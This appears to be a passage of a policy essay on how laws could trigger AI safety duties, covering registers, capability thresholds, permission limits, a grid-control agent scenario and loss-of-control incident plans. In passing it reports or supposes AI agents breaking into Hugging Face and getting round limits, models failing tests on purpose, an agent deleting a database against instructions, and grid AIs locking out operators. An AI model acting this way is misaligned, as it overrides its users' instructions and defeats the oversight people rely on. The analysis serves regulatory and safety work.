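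The present federal arrangement can have a similar effect without a statute. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this licensing in practice.

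Licensing normally comes with published criteria and a way to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Developers therefore have to satisfy officials without knowing what they require. Officials can act quickly on dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee, but outsiders can't tell whether officials held a model back because of its abilities or for another reason.

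Anthropic's proposed bill would put the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026, after the company had circulated it in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This standard would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But officials would find it very hard to meet for a loss of control that had not yet begun, since "imminent" suggests a danger about to happen and experts disagree by decades about the timing. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company has promised to revise that wording.

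California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns harm that has already happened. The state alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. To prove this, the state can rely on what OpenAI knew and failed to do, including the messages that one of its teams noticed in May. It doesn't have to show that the agents had goals of their own or that AI threatens humanity. Arguing that the agents acted on their own might even help OpenAI, if it could persuade a court that nobody would have expected them to. A lawsuit can encourage other companies to be careful, but it comes too late if the harm is one that courts cannot repair.

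Suppose a developer finishes a model and half of the experts consulted think it might escape control. The developer would probably not win approval under the American bill, but under Anthropic's, the government would probably be unable to stop the release. Under the present arrangement, nobody outside the administration could predict the result. A plaintiff in a case like California's would have to wait until the model caused damage.

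### What each trigger presupposes

A law can provide for an event without assuming it will happen, as a fire code does. The table therefore separates claims that must be true for a trigger to apply from claims that legislators treat only as possible. None of the triggers requires AI to differ in kind from human intelligence.

| Instrument | Trigger | Which of the four claims it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
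| EU AI Act, rules on uses (partly in force) | A listed use, such as ranking job applicants | None |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models (in force) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | General; escape treated as possible |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A developer signs and has a model with systemic risk | General; goals and escape treated as possible |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations; certain incidents | General; escape treated as possible |
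| S. 2938 (bill) | A system trained with more than 10^26 operations | None for coverage; goals and escape treated as possible |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Beating people in most domains, being able to disempower humanity, or having one precursor trait; a pause from 10^25 operations | General for the comparison with people; able to escape control for disempowerment, unless a person directs it; neither for precursor traits or the pause |
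| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (bill) | Ability to defeat state authorities and seriously damage national security | None if a person directs the system; otherwise able to escape control |
| Federal pre-release arrangement (operating) | Planned release of a leading model; criteria not public | None stated |
| Anthropic's proposal (draft bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a court | None; escape is one possible risk |
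| California's lawsuit against OpenAI (pending) | Foreseeable harm from inadequate safeguards | None |

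## Rules that do not depend on who is right

Several of these triggers already work without anyone having to decide what AI is. Regulators can look for proposed measures that do the same. People who see AI as an alien intelligence, as something that will escape human control, or as a mere tool may support the same rule for different reasons. The rule is easiest to defend if it has few downsides when any one of those reasons turns out to be wrong.

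### Registering advanced models

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes that governments begin by finding out what developers are building, through a national register. Before a developer could offer its most advanced model in a country, it would have to tell the government how much computing and data it used, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep the answers confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test.

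Customers would do much of the enforcement. A business buying access to a model would have to check that the model was registered, much as an employer checks that a new recruit may legally work in the country. The business's software might check every time it used the model. Suspending a registration would then lead law-abiding customers to stop using the model almost at once.

Hadfield's case for a register doesn't depend on her view that AI is not a normal technology. She points out that Hinton and Bengio shared computing's highest award with LeCun, who thinks their fears are ridiculous, and that private companies hold most of the evidence a government would need to choose between them. If LeCun is right, the register requires some paperwork and helps officials find that out. She and two colleagues first suggested a threshold just above the size of GPT-4 because the government lacked knowledge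 of models beyond that size. They did not claim that danger began there.

The power to suspend a model is harder to defend than the paperwork requirements. Officials could use it for political reasons, so a law would need published grounds for suspension and a quick appeal. The register would also miss models that a developer never offers to customers, including the internal model responsible for most of the July break-in. Extending the register to any advanced model that a company runs as an agent would close that gap but add a little paperwork.

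Hadfield would register AI agents too, and link each to a person or company that others can sue. If an agent orders 10,000 chairs and nobody pays, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. The register would also hinder an escaped agent, because a cloud company that checked registrations would refuse to rent it a computer, although the agent could use a stolen identity.

### Duties that begin with an ability

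A register shows officials what a model can do but does not require anyone to act on that information. A law could add duties that begin when a model shows a specified ability. For example, once a model could break into a well-defended test network unaided, its developer might have to monitor its reasoning, keep it off the open internet during tests and protect its weights from theft. Either a criminal or an AI agent with its own aims could misuse that ability, so people who fear only one of these still have a reason to support the rule. If both fears are mistaken, the developer will have paid for some unnecessary monitoring and perhaps lost a few weeks.

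Leading companies have already written triggers of this kind for themselves, but the triggers measure different things. In 2025, one of Anthropic's was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent required that a model had already sped up AI progress substantially, so a model could easily meet one test and fail the other.

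*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) compares these thresholds and concludes that loss-of-control triggers based on a system's abilities are not ready. Researchers disagree about which abilities a system would need to escape, including whether it must be able to copy itself, and they can't say how much of each ability is too much. Abilities can also combine, so a system that is fairly good at both hacking and persuasion might be more dangerous than one that is brilliant at hacking but can't persuade anyone.

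This is a serious objection to any law that tries to identify models capable of escape. It matters less for a law about breaking into networks, because testers can measure that ability and it is dangerous whoever directs it. But the tests would have to include groups of agents, since a model that fails alone can still join a real attack, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Failing a test shouldn't exempt a model, because it may have failed on purpose. Regulators could presume that each new model has its predecessor's dangerous abilities until the developer provides good evidence that it doesn't.

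### Independent testers and incident reports

Governments have trouble hiring enough people who can run such tests. Hadfield and Clark (2023) suggest in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the required result, such as self-driving cars that crash less often than human drivers. Competing private regulators would decide how to test for that result and what their clients had to do to achieve it. The government would check the regulators' results and could take away their licences. The nearest American model is FINRA, a private body that polices stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision, although FINRA has no competitors.

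A company would be tempted to hire the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator would lose its entire business if it lost its licence. Her argument is persuasive for car crashes, which a government can count every month. But nobody can count the AI escapes that a good test prevented, so a careless regulator might look as good as a careful one until the first disaster. For loss of control, officials would have to judge the testing methods themselves, which would require some of the expertise the scheme was supposed to save them from needing.

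The proposal also came from people with ties to the industry. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI when they wrote it. Even so, licensed examiners would improve on the investigation of the July break-in. OpenAI helped set the limits of that investigation, but a law could give examiners a right to the evidence.

Incident reports are even less burdensome. A law could define a reportable incident by what the system did, such as gaining access that its operator had not authorised or continuing to run after a command to stop. That definition would cover the July break-in without anyone first having to decide whether the agents meant to deceive anyone or had hurt someone, as California's law may require.

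The drawback is that regulators could receive thousands of trivial reports. Stix and colleagues describe two small failures. One AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to change the code. OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. Stix and colleagues call such cases "deviations" and warn that treating them as loss of control would be crying wolf. But they think some deviations may be early signs of something worse, and nobody yet knows which. If companies reported small cases on a one-page form, researchers could start to learn which ones matter.

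### Limits on access and permissions

Nobody can say which abilities lead to loss of control, so Stix and colleagues would regulate the conditions in which a model is used. They start with the job the system will do and where it will do it. A model that transcribes old military records needs fewer precautions than the same model choosing targets. They then look at what the system can access and what it is allowed to do with that access, and remove any access or permission the job doesn't require.

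Their worked example is an assistant that manages someone's email. Its maker proposes to give it internet access, the user's calendar and files, and permission to read, send and delete messages. The assistant can answer email without internet access, so it doesn't get any. It doesn't need permission to delete messages either, because archiving a message also clears the inbox and the user can undo it. With access to every file, the assistant could attach a confidential one by mistake, so the user gives it a single folder or approves each message before it goes out.

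These limits help whether the assistant has a bad goal, a criminal has hijacked it or it malfunctions. Stix and colleagues stress malfunction because it could still happen even if researchers solved alignment. For example, when asked about the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp", some older OpenAI models explained the word "distribute" instead. The case for preventing such a system from deleting data does not depend on a theory of machine goals.

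Limits also make a system less useful, so companies under pressure will loosen them. Stix and colleagues concede this and add that a more capable system might persuade people to give it more access or find a way around the limits, as the July agents did. For a system that is good at hacking, the most dependable limit may be having no physical network connection.

Stix and colleagues also argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which capable systems have so much access that a single malfunction or misaligned goal could cause a catastrophe. Since nobody can rule out either forever, they expect most paths from there to end in loss of control. But any steady risk will probably lead to disaster if people wait long enough. The chance of disaster would take almost 700 years to reach 50% if the risk were one in a thousand per year, but less than seven years if it were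 one in ten. A regulator needs to know which of these rates is closer to the truth, and their argument does not establish that.

### An AI agent that wants authority over a power grid

Suppose a utility wants an AI agent to balance supply and demand across part of its grid. The agent would start reserve power plants, charge and discharge large batteries, and cut power to some districts in an emergency. Utilities are moving towards AI in the control room, though not necessarily towards agents with this much control. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

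Stix and colleagues cite a RAND scenario in which utilities hand more and more control to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. The systems impose blackouts to balance the grid, and people respond by buying batteries, which increases demand. The systems then slow battery production, and some eventually lock out their human operators. Stix and colleagues assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. At $10,000 to $15,000 per missing megawatt-hour, the cost would be between about $0.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion.

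**A use-based rule** like the EU's would require the utility to test the agent for this job, keep records and put a person in charge of it. But a general requirement for human oversight doesn't settle whether the agent may cut off a district before anyone has looked at its reasons.

**A capability-based rule** would apply to the underlying model, perhaps before the utility knew about it. If the model could break into computer networks, its developer would have to take extra precautions. But the rule would miss a model that is poor at hacking but already has authority over the grid, which could black out a city by misjudging demand on a cold evening. It is also hard to choose a single ability to test for. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* finds no single narrow technical obstacle to a cyberattack causing $100 billion in damage. It estimates that such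 an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week, some 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record.

**A limit on permissions** would apply directly to what the agent asked for. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives guidance for industrial control systems. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. The agencies want data to flow out of the control network to the AI without a permanent connection back in. They would limit active control without human involvement, and they want the plant to return to ordinary automation or manual operation if the AI fails.

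Under that guidance, the agent would get much less control than it sought. It could study a copy of the sensor data and recommend starting a power plant, but an operator would decide. The utility might also let it charge one battery, with a separate conventional controller to stop the battery from running too low. At worst, a mistake by the agent would then leave the grid without that battery. Some faults need a response before any person could approve one. Ordinary automatic equipment can handle those faults, and the agencies warn that AI may be too slow for them.

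The three approaches differ in whether anyone has to judge the agent's goals:

| Rule | What it would require | Judgment about the agent's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Use-based | Tests for this job, records and human oversight | Not needed |
| Capability-based, with fixed safeguards | Tests for a listed ability, then set precautions | Not needed |
| Capability-based, with proof of good behaviour | Evidence that the model would not misuse the ability | Needed |
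| Limit on permissions | Only the access the job requires, with manual control as a fallback | Not needed |

If the agent performed well for two years and the utility asked to remove the human operator, the regulator would have to consider the agent's goals again, because they partly determine whether it would behave the same way unsupervised. The regulator can put off that question by widening the agent's authority in small steps, as long as the grid could survive the agent's worst mistake at each step, which it could not if the agent had full control.

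Human approval may also weaken over time. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it, and they recommend training staff to check the AI against other instruments and their own senses. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities identified their "growing dependency" on AI as a risk. A regulator could go further and require utilities to run their control rooms without AI on certain days each year.

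### Planning for a loss of control

Officials need to know what to switch off if the limits fail. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different plans for accidents and for systems that are working against people. Accidents call for circuit-breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like the cut-offs for share trading. Governments could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. Against a hostile system, officials would escalate from isolating some machines to shutting down networks and data centres, and in the worst case the power supply.

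After stopping the system, responders would have to remove any dormant copies it might have left on other machines before they reconnected anything. Shutting off the power could kill people who depend on medical equipment.

This is the only measure here where the system's goals matter from the first hour. A quick reset is right after an accident but dangerous if a hostile system is waiting for it. Responders may not know which they face. The motives of the July agents, for example, became clearer only after investigators studied the transcripts. Responders could keep the affected machines disconnected until they had ruled out a hostile system, and accept a longer outage if the cause turned out to be an accident.

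Officials can practise some of this beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a "robot insurgency". Such exercises are useful even if no AI ever rebels, because a team that has practised disconnecting a data centre is also better prepared for an ordinary cyberattack or a faulty software update.

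Early warning may be the weakest part of these plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to be gradual more often than sudden, so there might be no obvious moment to activate a plan. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and accepts that in some scenarios people could never regain control. No response plan helps in those scenarios, so people would have to prevent them, for instance by installing physical shutdown controls at power stations that no software could override.

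### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help society absorb failures it did not foresee. Jackson (2026), writing for RAND, makes a similar case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, no matter how good their safety devices are. Adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems should make these "normal accidents" more common.

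Jackson's argument should also appeal to people who mainly want their country to win the AI race. Suppose one country gains $500 billion a year from AI and loses $200 billion to accidents. A rival that adopts AI more slowly but withstands accidents better gains $400 billion and loses $50 billion, so it comes out $50 billion ahead every year.

Resilience can mean spare electrical transformers, offline backups, and hospitals that can run on paper records for a week. It also makes the emergency plans more credible. Gruetzemacher points out that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that food and medicine will still be delivered. These measures waste the least if the fears about AI are wrong, since a spare transformer is just as useful after a storm.

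Resilience measures still cost money every year. When a company pays for spare capacity, much of the benefit goes to others, so most companies will buy too little unless a government pays for it or requires it. Resilience also doesn't help if a disaster leaves no survivors. Jackson's argument is strongest for futures between abundance and extinction, which are the ones he mainly writes about.

### The case that no middle course exists

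People who want a ban can accept everything said here about costs and still reject the whole package. If MIRI is right about how superintelligent AI would behave, the AI would fool the testers and get around the limits on its access, and the emergency plan would start too late. Modest rules could also make things worse by persuading the public that the problem is under control. Gruetzemacher's own framework gives this view some support, because it includes cases in which no response works.

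The best answer is that a ban would need some of the same measures. A government can't prohibit models it doesn't know about, and it could stop their use more easily if customers already checked a register. Evidence from incident reports could also persuade a legislature to go further. But this answer assumes that a serious warning will come while people can still act on it. If the first serious failure is too severe to recover from, the middle course fails, and its low cost doesn't make up for that.

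Opponents of regulation worry that even light requirements will protect the largest companies. If registration, testing and reporting cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Cautious customers might also avoid a small developer in case officials suspended its registration. Hadfield thinks disclosure need not be a major burden on developers of any size, but her disclosure forms would be only part of the cost.

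A revenue threshold like California's would exempt small companies, including any with a dangerous model. Governments could instead pay for small developers' tests. Limits on permissions put small developers at less of a disadvantage, because the utility or hospital that runs a critical system can carry most of the duty, whichever developer it buys from. A utility might still choose a well-known supplier because that supplier's engineers could help with the paperwork.

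Opponents also fear that a register will gradually turn into a licence, as officials add conditions that only rich companies can meet. Legislators could guard against this by making the law expire after five years unless they renewed it. That would reassure people who think AI is an ordinary tool, but anyone who expects it to become much more dangerous would see the protection ending when people needed it most.
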